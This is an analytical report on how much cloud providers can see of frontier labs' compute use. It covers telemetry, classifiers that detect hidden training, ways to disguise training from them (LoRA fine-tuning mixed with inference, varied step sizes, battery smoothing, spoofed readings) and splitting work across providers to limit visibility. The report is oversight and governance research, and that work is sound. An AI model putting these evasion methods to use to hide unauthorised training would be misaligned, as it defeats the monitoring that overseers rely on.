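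It is also unclear whether Google can see anything about the leased chips. Google runs the TPUs that Anthropic rents through Google Cloud, but by default it doesn't run those that Anthropic leases in someone else's building. It might still receive some data from the leased chips through software updates or repairs, though the contract could forbid this. The published accounts of the leases don't resolve the question. Google reportedly discussed a financial guarantee of the rent with Anthropic, but that would not by itself give Google access to the machines.

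The shares depend considerably on how much Google can see of the leased TPUs. If it could see them as well as those in its own cloud, it could observe machines worth 42 per cent of the $657 billion. That figure would rise to between 51 and 53 per cent with the TPU capacity due from 2028, if Google could see all of that too. If Google sees nothing of the leased chips, it can observe only the 17 per cent in its own cloud, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft together run machines worth about 41 per cent.

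22V Research estimates that Broadcom chips will make up more than 70 per cent of Anthropic's fleet by the end of the decade. The estimate counts chips by maker, including those that other companies host, so the fleet could depend mostly on one chip design even if many firms owned the buildings that house it.

### What Anthropic uses the compute for

Tom's Hardware made a rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use by subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and of free access to Claude from the company's total spending.

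| Spending on compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most (estimate) | $119 million | $640 million |
| Training, research and internal use, at least (estimate) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving paying customers slightly more than doubled. Serving customers fell from as much as 44 per cent of the total to at most 27 per cent. Most of the growth was therefore in work that Anthropic's own staff direct, which is also the work an insider could most easily use as cover.

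Part of the $5.93 billion paid for Anthropic's staff to use Claude. They clearly use it extensively, since Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude models wrote 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. But the amount of code a model writes is a poor guide to how much computing it uses, and a single training run could easily use more computing than a great deal of programming.

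The published figures don't divide these purposes by supplier. UA.News reports that Anthropic has built its own software to distribute work across Trainium chips, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. A supplier with a sixth of the contracts could therefore host much more than a sixth of the research, or hardly any of it. Anthropic can also change how it divides the work without signing a new contract.

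## What a provider can observe about a customer's work

A provider can't tell from its contract what its machines are doing, so it has to measure their activity. Heim and colleagues examined how much providers could learn this way, using interviews with commercial providers and the privacy policies of AWS, Microsoft, Google, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Lambda. Each of those six companies now has contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic or both.

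A provider could learn about a customer's work from the contract, measurements of the cluster, measurements inside the chips, and the job's code and data. Providers routinely hold the contract and the cluster measurements, and some also collect chip measurements. They normally don't look at the code and data, which would tell them the most.

### The contract and the reserved machines

A provider knows which machines a customer has and for how long, because it bills for them. Heim and colleagues consider these records very hard or impossible for a customer to falsify. The provider also knows which machines can communicate with each other, and therefore which ones could work on the same job.

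These records show what a customer could do. A customer who rents tens of thousands of accelerators joined by a fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. This works well for picking a frontier lab out of a list of ordinary customers. It doesn't help much in identifying training runs once the provider knows the customer is Anthropic, because Anthropic also uses such clusters for inference.

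Providers also record user names, internet addresses, device identifiers and times of access, but these records may not identify who ordered a job. Customers who rent infrastructure decide for themselves which job runs on which machine (Canini, Benson and colleagues, 2025, *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads*). If a lab reserves a cluster for years and runs its own scheduling software on it, the provider's records will probably show the few engineers who administer the cluster. The researcher or executive who submitted a particular job would appear only in the lab's own logs.

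### Power and network traffic

Providers measure power draw and network traffic to keep their machines working properly. Power draw shows whether a machine is busy and gives a rough idea of scale, though it isn't proportional to the computing done. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, and notes that a load of that size doesn't by itself identify a site as an AI data centre.

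Traffic between machines is more informative. During pretraining, accelerators repeatedly exchange updates in patterns that depend on how engineers have divided the model across the accelerators. The company that runs the cluster's internal network can see this traffic, but an internet carrier can't because the traffic stays on that network.

A provider can also use traffic in and out of the cluster to infer what a customer is doing. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to have little contact with the internet, whereas a service like ChatGPT constantly receives requests and returns answers. Providers meter this traffic and sometimes charge for it. Traffic can also indicate whether machines elsewhere are working on the same job.

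Accounts differ on how well providers understand these measurements. The companies that Heim and colleagues interviewed often used them to learn about customers' jobs and improve their own services. But Canini and colleagues, who include Microsoft researchers, complain that providers know too little about customers' communication patterns to manage the machines efficiently. Both accounts could be right, because a network switch can count the data passing between two machines without revealing which step of which job produced it.

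### Measurements inside the chips

Accelerators record their own activity, including how busy their processing units are and how fast data moves to and from memory. Heim and colleagues found that some providers collect these figures with existing tools. The level of activity and its pattern over time help distinguish one kind of work from another.

Nvidia's standard utilisation counter measures the share of time in which a chip was running anything at all. A chip can therefore show 100 per cent utilisation while doing less than half the arithmetic it could.

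GPU telemetry is only as reliable as the software that reads it. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that current GPUs offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced adversary can modify or virtualise the chips. A customer who controls the machine's operating system could send the provider false readings. Insiders could do this only if they controlled the monitoring software or had help from someone who did.

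### Code, data and models

A provider that could inspect the job itself would see which model is running, what data it is learning from and what instructions it has received. Providers have designed their services so that they typically can't inspect or keep this information. According to Heim and colleagues, a provider will look at customer data only if it has permission, needs to do so to keep the cluster working, or is legally required to.

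Without this access, a provider can't check whether a training run is removing a model's guardrails or tell which model a customer has deployed.

### Estimating the total amount of computing

A provider can estimate the total number of operations its machines have performed for a customer with a simple formula:

**FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it actually achieves. Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. The total is

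100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

This is about three times the threshold in a US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, that required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations.

| Input | Value in the example | What the provider knows |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | Exact number, from its own inventory and billing |
| Peak speed | 10^15 operations a second | The manufacturer's figure, but it varies with the number format the customer uses |
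| Utilisation | 40% | A guess, unless the provider can read the chips' counters |
| Time | 90 days | Exact rental period; power or chip measurements show when the machines were busy |

Utilisation is the least certain input. At 20 per cent the total would be 1.6 × 10^26, and at 60 per cent it would be 4.7 × 10^26. A provider that knows nothing about utilisation can still calculate an upper limit of 7.8 × 10^26 by assuming 100 per cent.

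The estimate also depends on peak speed, which for many chips is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Heim and colleagues calculate that around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation would perform 10^26 operations. With the peak speed in the example above, the same cluster would perform 1.6 × 10^26.

Even a perfect estimate gives only the total computation the chips did. The 3.1 × 10^26 operations could be one training run, thousands of experiments or three months of answering customers. A private training run on 1,000 of the 100,000 chips would mostly displace other work and barely change the total.

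### How a provider could recognise training

Workload classification means inferring the type of a job from measurements, without reading its code or data. Heim and colleagues outline how a provider might do it:

1. It lists the hardware configurations it offers that are large enough to train a frontier model efficiently.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration and records the power, traffic and chip measurements, labelling each recording with the type of job.
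3. It uses the recordings to set thresholds, or to train a classifier, and tests the result.
4. When a customer uses one of these configurations, the provider verifies who the customer is and asks what the machines are for. It then compares that declaration with the classifier's output and investigates if the two disagree or the classifier is unsure.

The simplest classifier uses only thresholds. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose one with thresholds for a job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the network between its machines. If the customer declares that the job is training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise, a job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, one that exceeds only one or two as "potentially training", and one that exceeds none as something else.

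Seferis and Fist argue that customers can't defeat this method by disguising a training run, because they can add fake activity but can't reduce the computing the run needs. They accept many false alarms in order to miss very little. That may be sensible for a law about large training runs, since only a few companies would face inspections.

It is much less effective at finding misuse inside a frontier lab. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 operations for a single job. The cluster in the example above would pass that in about seven hours, whether it was training a model or serving customers. Nearly all of a lab's large jobs would therefore at least count as potential training. A small private training run, however, might stay below every threshold.

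### How well classifiers do in tests

Better classifiers look at how measurements change over time. In early work that Heim and colleagues cite, researchers recorded more than 3,000 AI jobs on a supercomputer at MIT, and classifiers identified with 95 per cent accuracy which of ten model designs each job used. Heim and colleagues doubted that classifiers would do as well on commercial clusters, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be far too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer.

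Several tests from 2026 check whether a machine is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine standard readings from Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use. They classified the readings with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a GPU's power cables, so the customer's software could not falsify the readings. They found that training can be recognized mainly by a brief drop in the chip's power draw at the end of each step, when the model's parameters change.

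In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a similar probe but gave his detector no examples of training. The detector learned how the current behaved during idle time and inference on one GPU, and raised an alarm when the current looked different. Over a day of testing, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden between periods of inference, typically within three seconds.

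Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether a single power meter for a whole site would be enough to detect training. In synchronised training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Their detector follows that rhythm even when the timing of the pauses drifts.

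| Test | Data | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, one reading a second | 98.2% accuracy across all runs, some of them disguised | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one H200, covering 17 language models | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with an extra rule |
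| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 | At least 99.9% of training periods detected | At least 99.9% across five disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power for a whole data centre | At least 96% detected, with 1% false alarms | 87% of runs detected within a day |

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier scored highly, but it wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the work that wasn't training. A provider could set it to raise fewer false alarms, but it would then miss more training.

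In both Rahman and Tajdari's test and Gargiulo and Kulp's, the hardest disguise to detect was a small amount of fine-tuning mixed with a lot of inference. The fine-tuning used LoRA, a low-compute method that changes only a small fraction of a model's parameters. This matters because a group of insiders who wanted a version of the lab's model without guardrails would probably fine-tune the existing model, which is a much smaller job than pretraining a new one.

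Disguising training makes it less efficient, however. The methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The best way to evade Kimpson and colleagues' site-wide meter was to vary the amount of work in each step, which required 93 per cent more computing to train a small model to the same standard. An insider with a large share of the lab's compute might accept that.

Kimpson's method also depends on an honest record of normal work. When 90 seconds of training were added to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the method no longer detected one kind of disguised training at all. A provider would need the lab's help to make this record and would have to update it whenever the lab's normal work changed. On a cluster where the lab legitimately trains models, training would have to count as normal, so the detector might also miss unauthorised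 training.

It isn't clear how far these results would carry over to a frontier lab. Rahman and Tajdari's largest real machines had eight GPUs, and the data-centre test used simulated power. None of the 2026 tests included Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which Anthropic uses in very large numbers.

### Kinds of work that look alike

Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to classify because the model uses inference to produce its attempts at a task, called rollouts. *ROSE* (2026) notes that the teams that handle rollouts and the teams that serve customers often work on the same inference software. It proposes borrowing chips that serve customers when demand for rollouts rises, so the same machine could switch between the two jobs.

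A provider that hosts a whole reinforcement-learning cluster might still recognise it from its network traffic. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster in which a small group of machines updates the model and a larger group uses it to generate attempts at tasks. The first group repeatedly sends the updated model to the second. These transfers should produce regular bursts of traffic that are absent when a model is only serving customers.

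The timing of the work can also help a provider judge whether a machine is serving the public or training a model. A lab's users send requests when they choose, whereas a training program selects its own tasks, groups them into batches and often repeats them, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A machine that generates text at a steady rate all night is therefore less likely to be serving the public. But it isn't necessarily training a model, because it could be producing synthetic data or evaluating a new model, which labs also do routinely.

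Little published evidence shows whether a classifier could use these clues. Rahman and Tajdari's list of test jobs has no category for reinforcement learning. Kimpson and colleagues designed their detector for synchronised training, and warn that inference in large batches may produce a similar rhythm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) predicts that training and inference will become harder to separate as the two converge.

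Telling a lab's internal use from customer traffic is harder still. The same model runs on the same chips in both cases, and the content of a request hardly affects the measurements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that a model will look very similar whether it is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. The same is presumably true of questions about how to win an election fairly and how to rig one.

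The provider's best clue would be traffic in and out of the cluster. If thousands of chips were running a model and almost nothing was leaving the site, the model probably wasn't serving customers. But this would only show that the lab was using its own model, which both labs do on a large scale. An insider could also send requests through the system that handles customer traffic, which would make internal use look like customer use.

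### What narrows the view further

The estimates above assume that a provider can take the measurements it wants. Several common arrangements prevent this.

Confidentiality terms are the most common protection for a customer's work. They mainly cover the customer's code and data, but they can also restrict what a provider does with the measurements it collects. Heim and colleagues think a provider would have to explain in its terms of service how it collects, stores and uses detailed measurements for oversight. A lab that spends tens of billions of dollars can probably negotiate those terms.

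On a shared server, the provider normally runs a hypervisor, a program that divides the machine among customers and lets the provider observe them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer who hides training doesn't control the hypervisor or the server's underlying operating system. Some customers, however, rent bare-metal machines, on which they control all the main software, including the operating system. The provider then can't rely on chip readings that pass through the operating system, but it can still measure power and network traffic from outside the machine.

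Confidential computing, also called encrypted processing, hides a customer's code and data from the provider while a job runs. Nvidia's H100 and recent server processors from AMD and Intel include a protected area for this. The provider still knows how many chips the customer rents, how much power they draw and roughly how much data moves between them.

The same technology could also let a provider learn more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a customer could use it to prove chosen facts about a job without revealing the code or data. For example, a lab might prove that it had run a required safety test on a model. This would help against insiders only if someone else decided which facts the lab had to prove and the proof covered every job.

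A provider sees least when it leases a whole site to one lab. If the lab runs the computers and the internal network itself, the landlord may see little more than the building's power use, cooling and external connections. But because the lab is the only tenant, the landlord could use the site's total power use to estimate the lab's computing there to within a broad range. For example, the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier would draw about 100 megawatts if its chips resembled H100s.

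The landlord might also be able to detect synchronised training. Kimpson and colleagues' method needs an electricity meter that takes at least two readings a second, many more than ordinary billing requires. Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm in power use and hide the training without slowing it down.

### What the providers' own documents describe

The large providers' documents mostly cover staff access to customers' content. AWS says its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its rented servers, gives AWS staff no way to log in to the servers or read their memory. Microsoft and Google emphasize permission and records more. Azure's Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or reject a Microsoft engineer's request to access their data during a support case. Google Cloud's Access Transparency gives customers a log of what Google's staff did with their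 content.

Oracle offers bare-metal servers without an Oracle hypervisor, and CoreWeave runs customers' jobs directly on the hardware. But CoreWeave's documentation describes monitoring tools that show the utilisation, temperature and power of individual GPUs. So a provider may still be able to collect chip measurements from a bare-metal machine, especially if the customer wants help finding faulty chips.

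These protections leave the provider with its billing records, so if it investigates a customer, it may have to rely mainly on its own business records, as Microsoft did in 2025.

### Microsoft's review of its work for Israel's defence ministry

On 15 May 2025, Microsoft responded to reports that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud and AI services to harm civilians in Gaza. The company said it had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to find further facts. After interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, it said it had found no evidence that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people.

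Microsoft also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or the ministry's government cloud operations, which ran under contracts with other cloud providers. Even if its review found no problems at Microsoft, it could not show what the ministry did on those other clouds.

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure as part of a mass surveillance programme. Microsoft opened a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

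Smith stressed that Microsoft had not looked at the ministry's content. Its reviewers had used the company's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

Microsoft could therefore act against a powerful customer without reading its data, and it could disable particular services without closing the account. But its records became much more useful once journalists told it what to look for. Customers commonly buy storage in the Netherlands, and billing records alone would not have shown that this customer's storage held intercepted phone calls.

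## Which parts of AI development can be split between providers

A lab can easily place a job with another provider if its machines rarely need to exchange data with machines elsewhere. Pretraining is the hardest stage to divide, because all the chips in a run must combine their results every few seconds. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, and experiments and inference can run almost anywhere with suitable chips.

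### Why pretraining tends to stay in one place

A pretraining run is a long series of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers it learns, to fit that batch better. They then combine these adjustments, called gradients, and update the model. No chip can start the next step until the update is complete, so one slow or broken chip can hold up thousands of others.

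How much the chips must communicate depends on how engineers divide the work. In tensor parallelism, several chips share a single calculation, and in pipeline parallelism, different chips handle different layers of the model. Both require frequent exchanges within every training step. In data parallelism, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and works on a different part of the batch, so the groups need to exchange gradients only once per step.

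Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide a training run between sites. Google used it to train Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* In May 2025, Nvidia tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion parameters, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

Distance makes the exchange slower. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil explains that data is delayed at every connection and in the cable itself, and that the cables between sites have limited capacity. The volume of data is a bigger problem than the travel time, which is manageable with a few dozen sites. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes 24 milliseconds to cross a network of 4,800 kilometres, while a training step in its example takes almost five seconds.

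A provider that hosts a whole pretraining run can see thousands of chips working together for weeks, and can estimate how much computing they did. It would not see the experiments that led up to the run if the lab did them elsewhere.

### How much data two sites would have to exchange

Suppose a lab trains a model with one trillion parameters at two sites, and each step takes five seconds. If the lab stores each gradient value in 16 bits, every synchronisation sends this much data in each direction:

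10^12 parameters × 16 bits = 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or 16 terabits.

Suppose also that training pauses during the transfer, and that the lab accepts a delay of at most 5 per cent. If the sites synchronise at every step, the transfer has to finish in a quarter of a second:

16 terabits ÷ 0.25 seconds = 64 terabits per second.

That is about a third of the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. If the sites synchronise only every hundred steps, they have 25 seconds for the transfer and need a hundredth of the bandwidth. They need even less if the chips can keep computing while the data travels.

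| | Every step | Every hundredth step |
|---|---|---|
| Time between synchronisations | 5 seconds | 500 seconds |
| Bandwidth if training pauses for the transfer | 64 terabits per second | 640 gigabits per second |
| Bandwidth if training continues during the transfer | 3.2 terabits per second | 32 gigabits per second |

Compressing each value from 16 bits to four would reduce the last figure to 8 gigabits per second, which a 10-gigabit business internet connection could carry. But the two copies of the model become different between synchronisations, so the lab needs a training method that can merge them without making the model worse.

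### Methods that synchronise less often

Researchers at Google DeepMind developed a family of such methods called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. The basic version works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same model and trains it on its own share of the data for a set number of steps, such as 100.
2. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
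3. The sites average these changes. With M sites, the average is Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ_start − θ_m), where θ_start stands for the shared starting parameters and θ_m for the parameters that site m has reached.
4. A second optimisation algorithm uses the average to update the shared model, and every site continues from there.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight groups of chips could match ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) is less favourable. It estimates that going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Splitting a run between only two providers would presumably reduce performance less.

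The 2023 method still sends the whole model at once, so the link must handle large bursts of data. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, sent a few layers at a time, let the chips keep computing during the transfer and compressed each value to four bits. They trained a model with one billion parameters on 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The new method exchanged 11 terabytes between the groups of chips, compared with 4,418 for ordinary training, and the two models performed about equally well. In a simulation of a model with 100 billion parameters, the new method needed a link of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, compared with about 300 for ordinary data parallelism.

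The individual changes may not work on their own. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with only one of them, overlapping computing with communication. Training broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. The paper suggests that sending the model in parts may be crucial to keeping training stable.

Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, also lets sites work at different speeds. A central program collects updates from the sites that are ready while the others keep training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. In separate tests, models trained with the method averaged 64.1 per cent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 per cent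 for conventional training. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method reduced the required bandwidth from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

All these runs were tiny by frontier lab standards. The table compares some of them with Grok 4, which Epoch AI considered the largest training run as of October 2025. The figure for Decoupled DiLoCo assumes six operations per parameter per token, a common rule of thumb for training. INTELLECT-1 is a model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet with DiLoCo.

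| Run | Parameters | Operations | Fraction of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming DiLoCo, largest model | 4 billion | 2 × 10^21 | 1/250,000 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, test on a trillion tokens | 5 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 1/17,000 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,000 |
| Grok 4 | Not given | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models. The compute in these runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training, so it would take more than five years to catch up if both trends continued. The gap doesn't prove that the methods would fail at frontier scale, because the companies training over the internet have little compute, and those with enough can afford large data centres and so have less reason to try.

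### Linking large data centres directly

A lab with enough money could build a faster link and keep synchronising at every step. Epoch AI worked out what this would take for a hypothetical training run using 10 gigawatts of power. Its design places data centres near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States and connects them in a 4,800-kilometre ring. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and training it would take 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times as many as Grok 4 took.

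Each synchronisation would move about 1.1 petabits between neighbouring sites. This would take about 0.22 seconds over links of 6 petabits per second, lengthening training by at most 5 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

Epoch AI did these calculations for a single company's data centres, linked in a network that nobody has built. It expects developers to prefer one large campus until they need more power than a single site can get. Splitting a training run adds points of failure and requires permits in several places.

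Two providers would almost certainly notice a dedicated link of 64 terabits per second between their data centres, since each would have to install equipment for it. A DiLoCo run could use a much smaller connection. Each provider would then see what looked like a complete training run with regular transfers to another site, and might not realise that it hosted only half of a larger one.

### Reinforcement learning

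In reinforcement learning, the machines that update the model have to synchronise much as in pretraining, but the machines that generate attempts at tasks can work independently, as long as they receive a new copy of the model from time to time and send back their attempts. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they can keep using a copy that is two to five updates old, so they don't have to stop while a new one arrives.

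Each copy of the trillion-parameter model above would be two terabytes, or 16 terabits, and would take about 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. A million attempts, each 10,000 tokens long, come to only about 40 gigabytes at four bytes per token, which the same connection could carry in about half a minute. A lab would want a faster link to send updates often, but it could still be far slower than the one pretraining needs.

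Prime Intellect used this division to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines generated attempts over the internet, and generating them took four times as much compute as the updates, according to Epoch AI. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in one place, so its experience doesn't show that distributing the work is better for large runs. Erdil told Transformer that researchers understand reinforcement learning less well than pretraining, and that its effect on where labs train is highly uncertain.

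A provider that hosts only the machines that generate outputs would see a great deal of inference and large files arriving at intervals. It would not see the updates, and might not know that the model was being trained. A provider that hosts only the machines that update the model would see the training but could badly underestimate its scale, because at INTELLECT-2's ratio it would host a fifth of the compute.

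### Experiments and inference

Most experiments are separate jobs that fit on one cluster. A lab can send ten of them to ten providers without connecting the providers to each other. Fine-tuning is also a separate job, so a lab can run it on a different provider from the one it used for pretraining.

A provider would see the experiments it hosts but not related ones run elsewhere. This leaves a large gap in what it can see, because final training runs can take up only a small part of a lab's research compute.

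Inference can be split just as easily, because each request needs only one group of connected chips holding a copy of the model, and the copies don't have to communicate. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude through all three of the largest cloud platforms: Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Foundry.

Each provider can see how busy its own machines are, but not how many copies of the model are running elsewhere. If a group at a lab ran 10,000 copies spread evenly over five providers, each provider would host 2,000 and could not work out the total from its own records.

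### Where Anthropic and OpenAI train and serve their models

Anthropic trains and serves Claude on Trainium2 chips at Amazon, but it has not said how much training it does elsewhere. Claude also runs on Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, but Anthropic has not published which models it trained on which chips.

Accounts of Project Rainier, Amazon's cluster for Anthropic, differ on its size and location. Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) reports 500,000 chips in late October 2025, half of Albergotti's figure, with more than a million due by the end of the year. Albergotti places the complex in three states, while Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* mentions only Indiana. Some of the difference may come from whether each account counts one site or several.

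Amazon builds the cluster from units of 64 chips with fast connections between them, according to Constellation Research. These accounts don't explain how data travels between the states, or whether Anthropic has ever spread a single pretraining run across sites. Because Amazon runs the whole cluster, it could in principle follow such a run from one site to another.

Outside estimates of where Anthropic does each kind of work can go out of date quickly. In *Amazon's AI Resurgence*, published in September 2025, Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) described three nearly finished Amazon campuses with more than 1.3 gigawatts of capacity solely for Anthropic's training. They believed that Google Cloud handled most of Claude's inference. By late October, however, most of the chips at Project Rainier were reportedly doing inference. The analysts may have been right about what Amazon built the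 campuses for, but outsiders could infer little from that about what the chips would do on a given day.

It was much easier to tell where OpenAI's work ran before it added other suppliers. Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that, as of June 2025, all of OpenAI's cloud spending, more than $10 billion, was still booked through Microsoft's Azure, though some of the work may have run in Oracle's buildings under the 2024 extension of Azure. Oracle says OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Astra at the Abilene site. That site had 240 megawatts of capacity when Epoch AI wrote about it in October 2025, and the developers planned to expand it to 1.2 gigawatts.

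### Could one pretraining run span two providers?

Published accounts of frontier training across several sites mostly involve one company's data centres. Google trained Gemini in its own data centres, and Microsoft has described plans to link Azure regions for large training runs. Transformer reports that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed to Microsoft's fibre contracts, worth more than $10 billion, as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across data centres. Even if he was right, those data centres would have belonged to one provider.

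Oracle named only Abilene when it described Astra's training. Anthropic calls Amazon its "primary" training provider, which allows for others, but a lab can train different models with different providers without dividing any single run between them. This evidence doesn't rule out a frontier pretraining run across two providers, because labs rarely publish details of where a run took place.

Differences between chips are one obstacle to such a run. An Nvidia GB200 can perform 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a Trainium2 only 667 trillion, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. A lab could compensate by giving the slower site a smaller part of each batch. The software is probably a harder problem, because the chips differ in their memory, networks and the tools that translate a program into instructions for them. Engineers would have to adapt the training program to each chip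 and check that the results agreed closely enough.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder version of this problem. The researchers trained a two-billion-parameter model on two kinds of TPU at once, both designed by Google and managed with the same software. The slowest group of chips ran 18 per cent behind the fastest, and the researchers added further differences in speed. When every group had to wait for the others, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. With Decoupled DiLoCo this rose to 100 per cent, and the model performed about as well.

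*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists training across the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as a possible use of Decoupled DiLoCo. The 12-billion-parameter run it cites as support was Google's own test and doesn't show that the method works between providers with different chips.

Anthropic could avoid the chip problem by choosing two of its several suppliers of Nvidia GPUs. It would still need a suitable connection between them, and both operators would have to cooperate on security and repairs. Single campuses are approaching or exceeding a gigawatt, so the lab might gain too little to justify the trouble.

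### What the host of a pretraining run would miss

The provider that hosts pretraining is therefore likely to see most of a lab's largest training run. After the run, the lab can copy the model to another provider, where it works without a connection to the machines that trained it. Copying the trillion-parameter model at 10 gigabits per second would take less than half an hour.

How much the original host sees after that depends on what else the lab runs there. Anthropic both trains and serves Claude on Amazon's cloud, so Amazon can observe part of the model's later use. A provider that hosted only the pretraining would see none of that use. Oracle may have a detailed record of when Astra's training began and how many chips it used, but if someone at OpenAI later ran thousands of copies of Astra on Azure, Oracle would have no record of them.

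## Who can see across providers

Only the lab has a complete view of its computing. OpenAI, for example, would know about both Astra's training at Abilene and any copies running on Azure, because its own staff send the work to both places. Investors, chip designers, lenders and researchers who study satellite images each see some of what happens at more than one provider. Since autumn 2026, a few outside evaluators have also worked inside the labs.

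### The labs' own records

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an October 2025 interview that senior leaders, including Altman, decide how to split the company's chips between research and products. The heads of research divide their share among projects, and a small team reassigns chips as projects start and finish. That team and the leaders above it can presumably see the whole allocation.

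Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Such a snapshot gives outsiders some idea of what a lab works on, but only in broad categories that the lab chooses. An unauthorised project run on a research budget would probably count as research.

Neither company appears to have published how it logs individual jobs, how long it keeps the logs or who can change them. But software that shares thousands of chips among many teams has to keep track of which account submitted each job and which machines it is using. With these records, either company could link a job to an account within minutes, even if the chips belonged to five different providers. The records would be weaker evidence of the job's purpose, because a label such as "safety test" is whatever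 someone chose to type.

The logs are a much better check on junior staff than on leaders. An engineer running a private job would have to hide it from the people who administer the system. A chief executive could ask those people to leave a confidential project out of the logs, and the request might not seem strange at a company with many real secrets.

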